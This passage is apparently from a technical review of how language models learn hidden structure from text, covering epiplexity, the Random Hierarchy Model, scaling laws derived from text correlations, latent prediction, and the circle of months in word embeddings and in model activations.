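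The theory specifies which contexts a perfect predictor must distinguish, but as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, it makes no prediction about sequences held out of training. For example, it doesn't explain how a model would handle "axolotls" with a verb that the word never appeared with in training.

### Structure for a learner with limited computation

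A perfect predictor has unlimited time, and a language model doesn't. Finzi and colleagues therefore take the two-part score and add a time limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within $T$ steps, they pick the one with the smallest expected total:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\bigl\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\bigr\}.$$

The length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The remaining expected code length, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, measures the information that looks random to that learner.

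The string 010101… is almost completely redundant, yet its epiplexity is tiny, because one short instruction describes it. Coin flips also have low epiplexity, because the best program just gives every outcome the same probability and the rest is noise. The output of a good pseudorandom generator counts as noise too, even though a short program produced it, because no fast program can distinguish it from coin flips. The digits of π also have low epiplexity, because a short program can compute them given enough time, and with too little time they look random, as far as anyone knows.

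For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve. If $P_i$ is the model after $i$ training steps and $P_M$ the final one, the estimate is

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \bigl(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\bigr),$$

where $Z_i$ is the training text at step $i$, scored before the model trains on it. This is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Imagine two datasets on which the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3, over 1,000 tokens for one and a million for the other. The final code lengths are equal, so the models have learned to exploit the same amount of redundancy per token. The estimated structure, though, is 2,500 bits in one case and 2.5 million in the other.

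The estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result needn't be a bound on anything. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and they add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. By the stricter method, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least, since over 99% of their information was noise. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

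Epiplexity counts bits of structure of any kind. Many unrelated facts that recur across texts would raise it, just as grammar does, so a high value doesn't prove abstraction.

### Structure that the source doesn't contain

A model with limited computation may need to learn more than the rules that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can pick the culprit first and invent clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to reason from the clues.

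One experiment trained a model on sequences built from eight symbols, each with its own probabilities for what follows it. The text gave the model these probabilities for some symbols and hid them for others. The model's final loss matched the best achievable by a model that looks up the given probabilities and estimates the hidden ones by counting. The program that generated the sequences only looked up probabilities, so the model learned a method that the program didn't use. Estimated epiplexity was higher when the text hid some of the probabilities than when it hid all or none.

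Another experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. One such rule, Rule 54, creates patterns that travel and collide. A network that had to predict the outcome of many steps in one go improved slowly, and its epiplexity rose as it received more computation. Above a certain computation budget, a network that wrote out the intermediate steps suddenly did better with a much shorter program, probably because it had learned the rule and ran it. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned regularities about the patterns because it lacked the computation to simulate every step. They infer this from loss curves, which can't confirm that the network represents travelling patterns at all. If they are right, networks learn some abstractions because their computation is limited, and wouldn't need them if they had more.

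### When a predictor can do without abstractions

The economy argument is weakest where memory is plentiful. A model with seven billion weights can easily store two million table entries, and the loss doesn't penalise it for doing so, though how much models actually memorise is a separate, measurable question. But a table of word pairs is the easy case. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and few long contexts recur. Ample memory therefore greatly weakens the case for abstractions about neighbouring words, but weakens it much less where a long phrase separates the subject from its verb.

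Storing frequent patterns is useful even for a model that has learned the relevant abstraction. For example, "If I were you" breaks the usual agreement rule, but a model that has stored the phrase can still predict it. Since most of the redundancy of English comes from nearby text, a model can make many of its predictions from stored fragments. Even where an abstraction would improve prediction, we can't infer which one a model will learn, because different internal variables can support the same predictions.

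Some abstractions also take too much computation to work out. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on rule 30, a much more chaotic automaton, and hid some of the starting cells. The training computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network had to try every combination. Solving a murder mystery may be similarly hard for a small model, which could lower its loss with less computation by favouring the suspect mentioned most in the last few pages.

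## How can hidden categories be learned from word statistics alone?

A language model has to find categories such as "plural" in unlabelled text, and linguists have long disagreed about whether that is possible. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear aren't enough to determine the grammar of their language, which suggested that much of that grammar is innate. Supporters of the distributional approach replied that the statistics of those sentences might be enough. Language models have since shown that a learner can acquire a language from examples alone, though they need far more examples than a child does.

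Theorists have worked out how a learner could discover hidden categories from word statistics alone in artificial languages. The learner groups strings that predict the same surrounding text, gives each group a label, then treats the labels as a new text and repeats the process.

### A toy grammar

An imaginary language has two equally common hidden categories, A and B. A appears in the text as "ab" or "cd", and B as "ad" or "cb", with equal probability in each case. The letter after each pair is either x or y. It is x with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

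A learner who counts which single letters come before x will find no pattern. Each of the letters a, b, c and d appears in one spelling of A and one spelling of B, so x follows half of the pairs that contain it. But x follows "ab" and "cd" 90% of the time and "ad" and "cb" only 10% of the time, so knowing the pair reduces the uncertainty about the next letter from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

The learner can now merge "ab" with "cd", and "ad" with "cb", because the pairs in each group behave alike. By merging them, it recovers a category that never appears in the text, and the label A predicts x exactly as well as the pair it replaces.

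The merge requires enough text. After $n$ occurrences of "ab", the measured share of x will typically be off by about $0.3/\sqrt{n}$. After a hundred occurrences, that error is 0.03, which is tiny compared with the gap of 0.8 between the two categories. Smaller gaps take more text to detect, and halving the gap quadruples the amount needed. If x followed A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, the learner would need about 2,500 occurrences of each pair just to bring the typical error down to half the gap.

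The same step works one level up. Suppose the text also contains passages with two pairs in a row, followed by p or q. The probability that p follows is 0.9 if the two pairs belong to the same category (AA or BB) and 0.1 if they differ (AB or BA). A learner who knows only letters needs statistics on 16 four-letter strings, while one who already has the labels A and B needs statistics on only four pairs of labels, and can merge AA with BB and AB with BA just as before. Two more levels would involve 256 and then 65,536 strings of letters, but still only four pairs of labels each time.

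This shortcut depends on x, because each level has to produce its own detectable pattern in the text. If the text contained only the longer passages, p would follow half the time whether the first pair was "ab" or "ad", and the same would be true of the second pair. Only the whole four-letter string would help predict whether p follows, so the learner couldn't discover A and B first.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

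Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, developed this idea into a theory of next-token prediction. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that they and three co-workers had introduced to study classification.

The grammar has $L$ levels of hidden symbols above the visible tokens, each level with its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Every hidden symbol has $m$ rules, each of which replaces it with a string of $s$ symbols from the level below. A program chooses these rules at random, except that no two symbols may share a string. To produce a sentence, the program picks a top symbol, replaces it with one of its $m$ strings, and does the same for each new symbol until it reaches the $s^L$ tokens. All choices are equally likely. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*,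 call the $m$ strings of one symbol synonyms, like "ab" and "cd" in the toy grammar.

In one of Cagnetta and Wyart's main experiments, $L=3$, $s=2$, $v=32$ and $m=8$, so each sentence has eight tokens. The grammar can produce only 67 million of the about 1.1 trillion possible eight-token strings. A sentence therefore carries 26 bits out of a possible 40, a redundancy of 35%, all of which comes from the hidden rules.

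The network's task is to predict the last token from the other seven. How strongly an earlier token correlates with the last one depends on how far up the tree their branches meet. If they meet at level $\ell$, the typical correlation is

$$C_\ell \simeq \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{2\ell-1}}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of all possible strings that the rules use. Measuring this correlation from $P$ sentences introduces random errors of about $1/\sqrt{v^2P}$. The correlation stands out from these errors once $P$ exceeds

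$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}.$$

Apart from the factor $1-f$, this is the number of ways the grammar can produce two tokens whose branches meet at level $\ell$. There are $v$ choices for the symbol where they meet, $m$ choices for its rule, and $m^2$ choices for the rules at each level below, because there are two branches. Each extra level therefore multiplies the data requirement by $m^2$, which is 64 here. Putting the experiment's values into Cagnetta and Wyart's formulas gives the following.

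| Preceding tokens the network can use | Possible last tokens, on average | Training sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | none |
| 1 | 8.7 | 340 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million |

The transformers' loss did fall in steps, at roughly these training set sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step.

The network would form categories for the same reason as in the toy grammar. The last token depends on an earlier pair only through the pair's parent symbol, so all the synonyms of one symbol have the same correlations with the last token, and a learner can group them. Grouping the nearest pairs takes $P_2$ sentences. The recovered symbols correlate more strongly with the last token than the tokens beneath them do, so the learner can then group pairs of symbols.

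The alternative, a table of whole sentences, would require all 67 million of them. With a fourth level, the table would require about $10^{15}$ sentences, whereas $P_4$ is about 90 million. In this case, abstractions reduce the amount of training data needed as well as the length of the description.

Cagnetta and Wyart also looked for the categories inside trained networks. They used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines neighbouring positions, and arranged the layers to match the tree. They then either replaced a hidden symbol in the input's tree or kept the symbol and redrew the rule beneath it. A layer that encodes only the hidden symbol should respond to the first change but not the second. With small training sets, the layers responded to both. Near the training set size predicted for each level, the higher layers stopped responding to redrawn rules. These networks had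 learned to represent different strings in the same way, though their architecture already matched the right tree. Cagnetta and Wyart haven't proved that training must lead a network to this strategy, and they didn't run this test on transformers.

### Why depth matters

A network needs a nonlinear step at each level of the hierarchy to merge synonyms without also merging different categories. Suppose it instead gave each letter in the toy grammar a number and added the two numbers in a pair. Merging synonyms would require "ab" and "cd" to have equal sums, and "ad" and "cb" to have equal sums. Both groups contain the same four letters, so they have the same total, and each pair's sum would be half of it. A and B would therefore have the same value.

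A shallow network with enough units could represent the final answer, but without intermediate categories to build on, it would have to learn a complicated function of the whole sentence at once. The earlier work on classification led to the conjecture that the number of examples needed to learn to name a sentence's top symbol grows as $m^L$ for a deep network and as $m^{s^L}$ for a shallow one. With $m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, these expressions equal 512 and about 17 million.

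*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves the half of this conjecture that concerns deep networks. The proof covers a convolutional network with one layer per level, trained one layer at a time on sentences labelled with their top symbol. The network learns the grammar from roughly $m^L$ examples, without access to the hidden symbols in between. It doesn't always recover the exact rules, but it finds substitutes that work equally well for the next layer. The proof's general method requires the label to correlate with the lower-level parts of the sentence, so that the first layer can learn something useful before the later layers have learned anything. The other half, that shallow networks perform poorly, remains a conjecture. The proof also assumes that the designer knows $s$ and can divide the sentence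 into the right groups of tokens, which nobody can do in advance for English.

### Grammars whose trees vary

In the original Random Hierarchy Model, tokens 1 and 2 always belong together, and so do tokens 3 and 4. A reader of English, however, has to work out which words belong together. For example, "the complex houses" looks like a noun phrase, but in some sentences "houses" is the verb.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, introduced this problem by letting every hidden symbol expand into either two or three symbols. Sentences therefore differ in length and shape, and the string "ab" might be a unit, part of a longer unit such as "abc", or the end of one unit and the start of the next. The task is root classification, not next-token prediction. The network is trained on sentences labelled with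 their top symbol and has to identify that symbol for new sentences.

Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that solves the problem from short strings. It measures how each neighbouring pair and triple of tokens correlates with the root, averaging over all positions. When the vocabulary is large, pairs that form a unit have much stronger correlations than pairs that are adjacent by chance, so the algorithm keeps the strong pairs and groups those that tend to occur with the same roots. For triples, it first subtracts the correlation that comes from the pairs inside them. It then uses the rules it has found to mark every place where a hidden symbol might be, and repeats the process with those symbols. Some of the marks are wrong, but Parley and colleagues proved that the errors become negligible as the vocabulary grows.

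They conjecture that deep networks need about as many examples as the algorithm does:

$$P^* \simeq \left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}.$$

Here $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per hidden symbol, and $p_2$ is the probability that a symbol expands into two. In one set of experiments, each symbol had a single two-symbol rule and $v$ three-symbol rules, so the formula predicts that doubling the vocabulary quadruples the data requirement. Convolutional networks and transformers both behaved this way. With three levels, the transformer needed far more examples than a network with the possible rule lengths built in, although its requirement grew at the same rate. The match in scaling is good evidence that these networks rely on the same correlations as the algorithm, but it doesn't establish that they follow the same steps.

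Parley and colleagues cite a result from the earlier work on fixed trees, where the experimenters chose the rules to remove the correlations between short strings and the root. Learning long sentences then became virtually impossible, even though the hidden tree still determined the answer. The toy grammar without x also lacks such correlations. A text can therefore be redundant and have a simple hierarchy behind it, yet give a network no practical way to find that hierarchy.

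### From correlations to a scaling law

Real text has no known tree, but we can measure how its correlations weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that a model trained on limited text can use only the context within which those correlations are detectable. They tested this on about a million characters of Shakespeare's plays. The correlation between characters fell with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$, so the amount of text needed to detect it should grow as $t^{2.8}$, or about sevenfold each time the distance doubles. Transformers with different context lengths stopped improving at training set sizes that fitted this prediction. The prediction also held for Wikipedia articles.

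*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to tokens and uses it to predict how the loss falls as the training set grows. The loss usually falls as a power law, and no earlier theory had predicted the exponent from the text itself.

Their derivation starts from two properties of the text. The first is that the strongest correlation between tokens $n$ places apart decays as $n^{-\beta}$. The second concerns $H_n$, the uncertainty about the next token for someone who knows the previous $n$. They assume that it approaches the entropy rate $H_\infty$ as

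$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma},$$

which is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis (the $\beta$ here is unrelated to the exponent in the formula for excess entropy). In a text of $P$ tokens, random errors in the measured correlations are proportional to $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ becomes detectable when $n^{-\beta}$ is about as large as these errors, so the usable context $n^*$ grows as

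$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The loss then has two parts. One is $H_{n^*}$, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor limited to $n^*$ tokens. The other is the cost of using those tokens imperfectly. If the second part shrinks faster than the first as the training set grows, it can be ignored, and substituting $n^*$ into the formula for $H_n$ gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

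Cagnetta and colleagues measured the exponents on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The last two rows of the table follow from their values.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of uncertainty, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
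| Growth in usable context with ten times the text | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fall in excess loss with ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The loss curves had about the predicted slopes. On WikiText, the fitted exponent agreed with the prediction, within the errors, across all eight training set sizes used for the fit. On TinyStories, it agreed for up to ten of the first twelve sizes. In a more demanding test, they examined the loss at each context length separately. These curves differed a great deal, but they fell approximately onto a single curve when the text size was rescaled by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$.

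This is an impressive result for a formula with no parameters fitted to the curves it predicts. But direct counting can't give $H_n$ for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of models trained on the largest amount of text. The prediction therefore doesn't come entirely from raw text. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. They also fitted the power law to the loss without subtracting an entropy rate, which assumes that the rate is small enough to ignore.

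The usable context was also short, at most a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, even with the largest training sets. In WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the power law for shorter distances. Nobody has yet tested the theory on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and it applies only when the amount of text limits the model, rather than its size or computing power.

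Abstractions matter to this argument because it assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context has become detectable. A model couldn't do that by storing each context in a table, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, and found that the avoidable part of the loss shrank faster than the theory requires. The models must therefore be generalising across contexts somehow. We can't tell from the scaling law whether they use hidden categories like those of the Random Hierarchy Model, since the law involves only pairs of tokens and the total loss.

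### Predicting latents instead of tokens

In these grammars, models trained on next-token prediction do learn deep categories, but very inefficiently. The target is always a visible token at the bottom of the tree. Higher categories are separated from that token by a larger number of randomly chosen rules, and each rule weakens the correlation between the category and the token.

Korchinski and colleagues asked what happens if a network predicts its own latents (the categories it has already found) instead of tokens. Their algorithm first records, for each string of $s$ tokens, how often each token appears in a neighbouring string with the same grandparent. It then groups strings with similar records and replaces each string with its group's label. At later levels, both the strings and the prediction targets consist of labels. Only three rules separate a string from its target at every level,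 so each level is as easy as the first.

Under mild conditions, latent prediction has been proved to need about $v m^3$ sentences, ignoring logarithmic factors, however deep the tree is. It can't recover the top symbols, which have no surroundings to predict. Token prediction is estimated to need about $v m^{L+1}$ sentences for a tree with $L$ levels. With $v=32$ and $m=8$, latent prediction would need about 16,000 sentences for a tree with either three or six levels, while token prediction would need about 131,000 for three levels and 67 million for six.

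In simulations of the algorithm, the amount of data required grew as $m$ to the power $3.1 \pm 0.3$. For a neural network built to carry out the same steps, the exponent was 2.9. Korchinski and colleagues also report $m^3$ scaling for data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representations of hidden parts of the input. Data2vec appears to work through the hierarchy level by level, although it wasn't designed to.

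The estimate of $v m^{L+1}$ for token prediction is lower than Cagnetta and Wyart's $v m^{2L-1}$ because it is based on the assumption that the network correlates the target token with categories it has already recovered, rather than with other tokens. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, transformers that predict the last token match the theory based on token pairs, while convolutional networks can do better because they apply the same weights at every position. Both estimates grow exponentially with depth, so comparing either one with latent prediction leads to the same conclusion.

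If language is anything like this grammar, token prediction is an inefficient way to learn high-level abstractions. This would fit Scheibner and colleagues' finding that models are slow to learn from distant text. Korchinski and colleagues suggest that it may also help explain why the largest language models train on $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens, over 100,000 times as many as a child encounters, though another possible explanation they mention is that children also learn from seeing and acting. Their theory doesn't establish that latent prediction would work better than token prediction on English. In this grammar, both objectives lead to the same hidden categories below the top level, but they differ in how much text a network needs to learn them.

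### How far do these grammars resemble language?

Some of the differences probably don't matter much. The Random Hierarchy Model uses all its rules equally often, whereas some words and constructions in English are thousands of times more common than others. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the sharp steps in the correlations to this uniformity and to the fixed tree. They expect their broader results to hold without either feature as long as correlations still decay as a power law, which they do in real text, at least over limited distances. Parley and colleagues have dropped the fixed tree and allowed ambiguity.

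Their grammars still have the same number of levels above every word, and each level has its own symbols. English reuses its rules, so a noun phrase can contain a clause that contains another noun phrase, as in "the key that the man in the park lost". The theory doesn't yet cover this kind of recursion. All these grammars are also context-free, meaning that a symbol's expansions don't depend on what surrounds it. This is true of most English syntax but not of every construction in every language.

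The biggest gap between the Random Hierarchy Model and English may be in what counts as a category. In the model, every string has exactly one parent and synonyms are interchangeable, whereas English words rarely are. "Keys" and "men" both go with "are", but only keys open locks. A learner that merged only words with identical surroundings would merge almost nothing. To find grammatical number, it has to notice that two words are alike in one respect even though they differ in others. A single word can also belong to many such groupings. The experiments with several independent sources, in which a transformer kept a separate belief about each, are closer to this than a single tree is.

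A network may also learn a rule that ignores the tree. Cagnetta and Wyart point to earlier studies in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical alternative, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one. For example, if every subject in a training text stood next to its verb, a network could predict the verb's form equally well from the nearest noun or from the subject. It can learn the difference only if the text contains enough sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", where the two rules predict different verb forms.

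## Why do months form a circle inside a model?

Two English words can be alike in one respect and differ in others, which the tree-shaped grammars of the Random Hierarchy Model can't capture. A table of how often words appear near each other captures this much better. The clearest example is the months, whose vectors lie roughly on a circle in calendar order in both simple word embeddings and large language models. Theorists can derive this circle from the table.

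The idea behind such tables comes from the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in the 1950s that words with different meanings tend to occur in different surroundings. J. R. Firth made the same point in 1957 when he wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

### From counts to coordinates

The standard way to compare a pair's frequency with chance is pointwise mutual information,

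$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. It is zero if the words ignore each other. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit if they occur together twice as often as chance would suggest. Its average over all pairs, weighted by $P_{ij}$, is the ordinary mutual information.

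A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Word2vec, a well-known method from 2013, learns these vectors by pulling words that occur together closer and pushing unrelated words apart. As *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) recounts, Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that the ideal dot products under this training equal the PMI minus a constant. Pairs that never occur together are awkward, because their PMI is minus infinity. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, therefore use a close substitute,

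$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which stays between −2 and 2. For a pair that occurs twice as often as chance, it gives 0.67, against a PMI of 0.69 in natural logarithms.

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, while an embedding usually has a few hundred dimensions, so the vectors can't reproduce every entry. To see what they keep, write the table as a sum of patterns:

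$$M_{ij} = \sum_{\mu} \lambda_\mu\, \phi_\mu(i)\, \phi_\mu(j).$$

Each pattern $\phi_\mu$ is an eigenvector of the table and assigns one number to every word. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. If word $i$ gets the coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\,\phi_\mu(i)$ for the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, the dot products between words match the table as closely as that number of dimensions allows. Word2vec-style training learns approximately these coordinates. It therefore keeps patterns shared by many words, which have large eigenvalues, and tends to lose those confined to a few words.

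Grammatical number can be one of these patterns. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) analyses a vocabulary in which each word has several yes-or-no attributes that separately influence which words occur together. The informative eigenvectors of the PMI table are simple linear functions of those attributes. "Keys" and "men" could therefore share a value for plural while differing in every other attribute.

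### The circle of months

Karkada and colleagues worked out what happens when the hidden attribute is continuous, like the time of year, rather than yes-or-no. They assume that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then appear together about as often as November and December.

On a calendar that wraps round, any such dependence is a weighted sum of cosines of the interval. If month $i$ has the angle $\theta_i = 2\pi i/12$, each cosine splits into two products:

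$$\cos n(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \cos n\theta_i \cos n\theta_j + \sin n\theta_i \sin n\theta_j .$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of two points on a circle. The eigenvectors are therefore sines and cosines, and the months' coordinates trace one circle for each $n$. At $n=1$, the months go around the circle once a year. At $n=2$, they go around twice, so January and July coincide. A plot of the three leading coordinates combines both coordinates of the first circle with one from the second, which bends the first circle into a saddle shape.

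In Wikipedia, the excess co-occurrence of two months shrinks roughly exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues place the year on a scale from −1 to 1 and call the decay length $\sigma$, so $\sigma = 1$ is half a year. For many evenly spaced words, the radius of each circle is then proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}} .$$

With $\sigma = 1$,

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\pi^2}} \approx 0.43, \qquad a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+4\pi^2}} \approx 0.22 .$$

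The second harmonic has about half the amplitude of the first (0.52, or 0.54 under the exact formula for twelve points). If the decay length were only one month, the ratio would be 0.78 and the saddle would be much more pronounced.

Embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia had the predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes. The absolute amplitudes were usually off because the simple theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

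Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a much smaller sample of 17 million words. The interval between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The months' positions matched the predicted ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

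They also showed that other symmetries lead to other shapes. In Bach's chorales, transposing or inverting two major or minor chords together barely changes how often they co-occur, so the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The learned chord vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For celestial objects, whose co-occurrence should depend on their separation in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere. Vectors from four old astronomy books matched a sphere only loosely, at 0.55, though the books had only 131,000 tokens in total.

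### Years and maps

Years don't wrap round the way months do. With the same exponential decay, their coordinates are still waves, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the years lie along an open curve with smaller ripples. The curve from Wikipedia has visible kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the interval between two years no longer determines how often they occur together.

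For places, geographic distance replaces the interval in time. Karkada and colleagues modelled the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that the co-occurrence of two states' names falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. The leading patterns in this model vary slowly across the map, and the patterns in real embeddings looked similar. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months, because they chose the model's two parameters by eye and judged the match the same way.

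The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a location from the vectors. A probe can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, much as a Fourier series does. When the probe uses $r$ components, the bound on its squared error shrinks as $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map. For the years from 1900 on, the fitting error fell at about the predicted rate.

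### Do large models have the same circle?

The proofs cover word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words. A transformer can learn much more, but Karkada and colleagues found similar versions of the circle of months, the curve of years and the maps of the states in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

Some patterns in Gemma's activations had nothing to do with time or place. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. Among the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from one-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. The resemblance makes it likely that pair statistics shape these activations, but nobody has derived the transformer's circle from its training.

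A circle of points also needn't mean that a model represents the positions between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the similar ring that weekdays form in Llama-3.1-8B. If the ring represented time continuously, Wednesday evening should lie well on the way to Thursday. Clock times shifted a weekday in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. When the researchers moved an early layer's activation steadily round the ring, the model's later behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

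Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays. Their result doesn't conflict with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts where the words lie but not how a model uses the gaps between them.

### Removing the months' evidence about each other

The obvious explanation for the circle is that months often occur together in lists and date ranges. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to the value for chance, as if no month made another more likely. (They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting sentences would also have changed other entries.)

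The table covered 25,000 words. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with 25,000 dimensions would reproduce the altered entries exactly, and the circle would vanish. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the values the researchers had erased.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable $t$, the time of year. Each seasonal word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability varies as

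$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent once the season is known, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr],$$

where $K$ measures how much the two seasonal curves overlap. The dependence on the interval alone, which the theory of the circle had to assume, now follows from the shared season.

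The model also explains why the circle survives. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while erasing the months' 144 entries reduces it by a fixed amount. If the twelve months were the only seasonal words, nothing of the pattern would be left. If they were 12 among 1,200 equally seasonal words, the eigenvalue would fall by only about 1%. An embedding with limited dimensions can't record 144 exceptions to such a broad pattern, so it fills in the erased entries to match the pattern.

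In smaller tests, adding ten seasonal words to the months was enough to restore the calendar order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The error shrank as one over the square root of the number of helper words, so four times as many words halved it. The researchers had picked the helper words for their known association with the months, which makes these tests easier than the one with the full vocabulary.

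Hundreds of words depend on the season, so each makes the others slightly more predictable, and together they encode the season redundantly. A learner can therefore recover this latent variable from many weak cues, even without the most direct evidence. Karkada and colleagues showed this for word embeddings, but they didn't train a language model on altered text.

### What a readable map is evidence for

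The same argument weakens a well-known case for world models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the activations. On names held out of the probes' training, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 for location and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

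Gurnee and Tegmark also noted that a model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe, which is trained on real coordinates, could then supply the map by learning where each country lies. When they held out whole countries from the probes' training, the probes did worse but still much better than chance, and tended to get the relative positions right. They called this weak evidence for a real map.

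*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tried simple word embeddings on the same names, which the earlier work had not done. The table gives results for the places and people that all four methods cover. GloVe is a word embedding similar to word2vec, and here each name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The entity vectors include one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, so places that share a name have different vectors.

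| Source of the vectors | Location, $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Median error in location | Year of death, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed vectors therefore give a rough map of where places are, even when no network processes the name. Some of the cues are incidental. For example, the vectors of eastern places are closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors of western places are closer to those of American university names.

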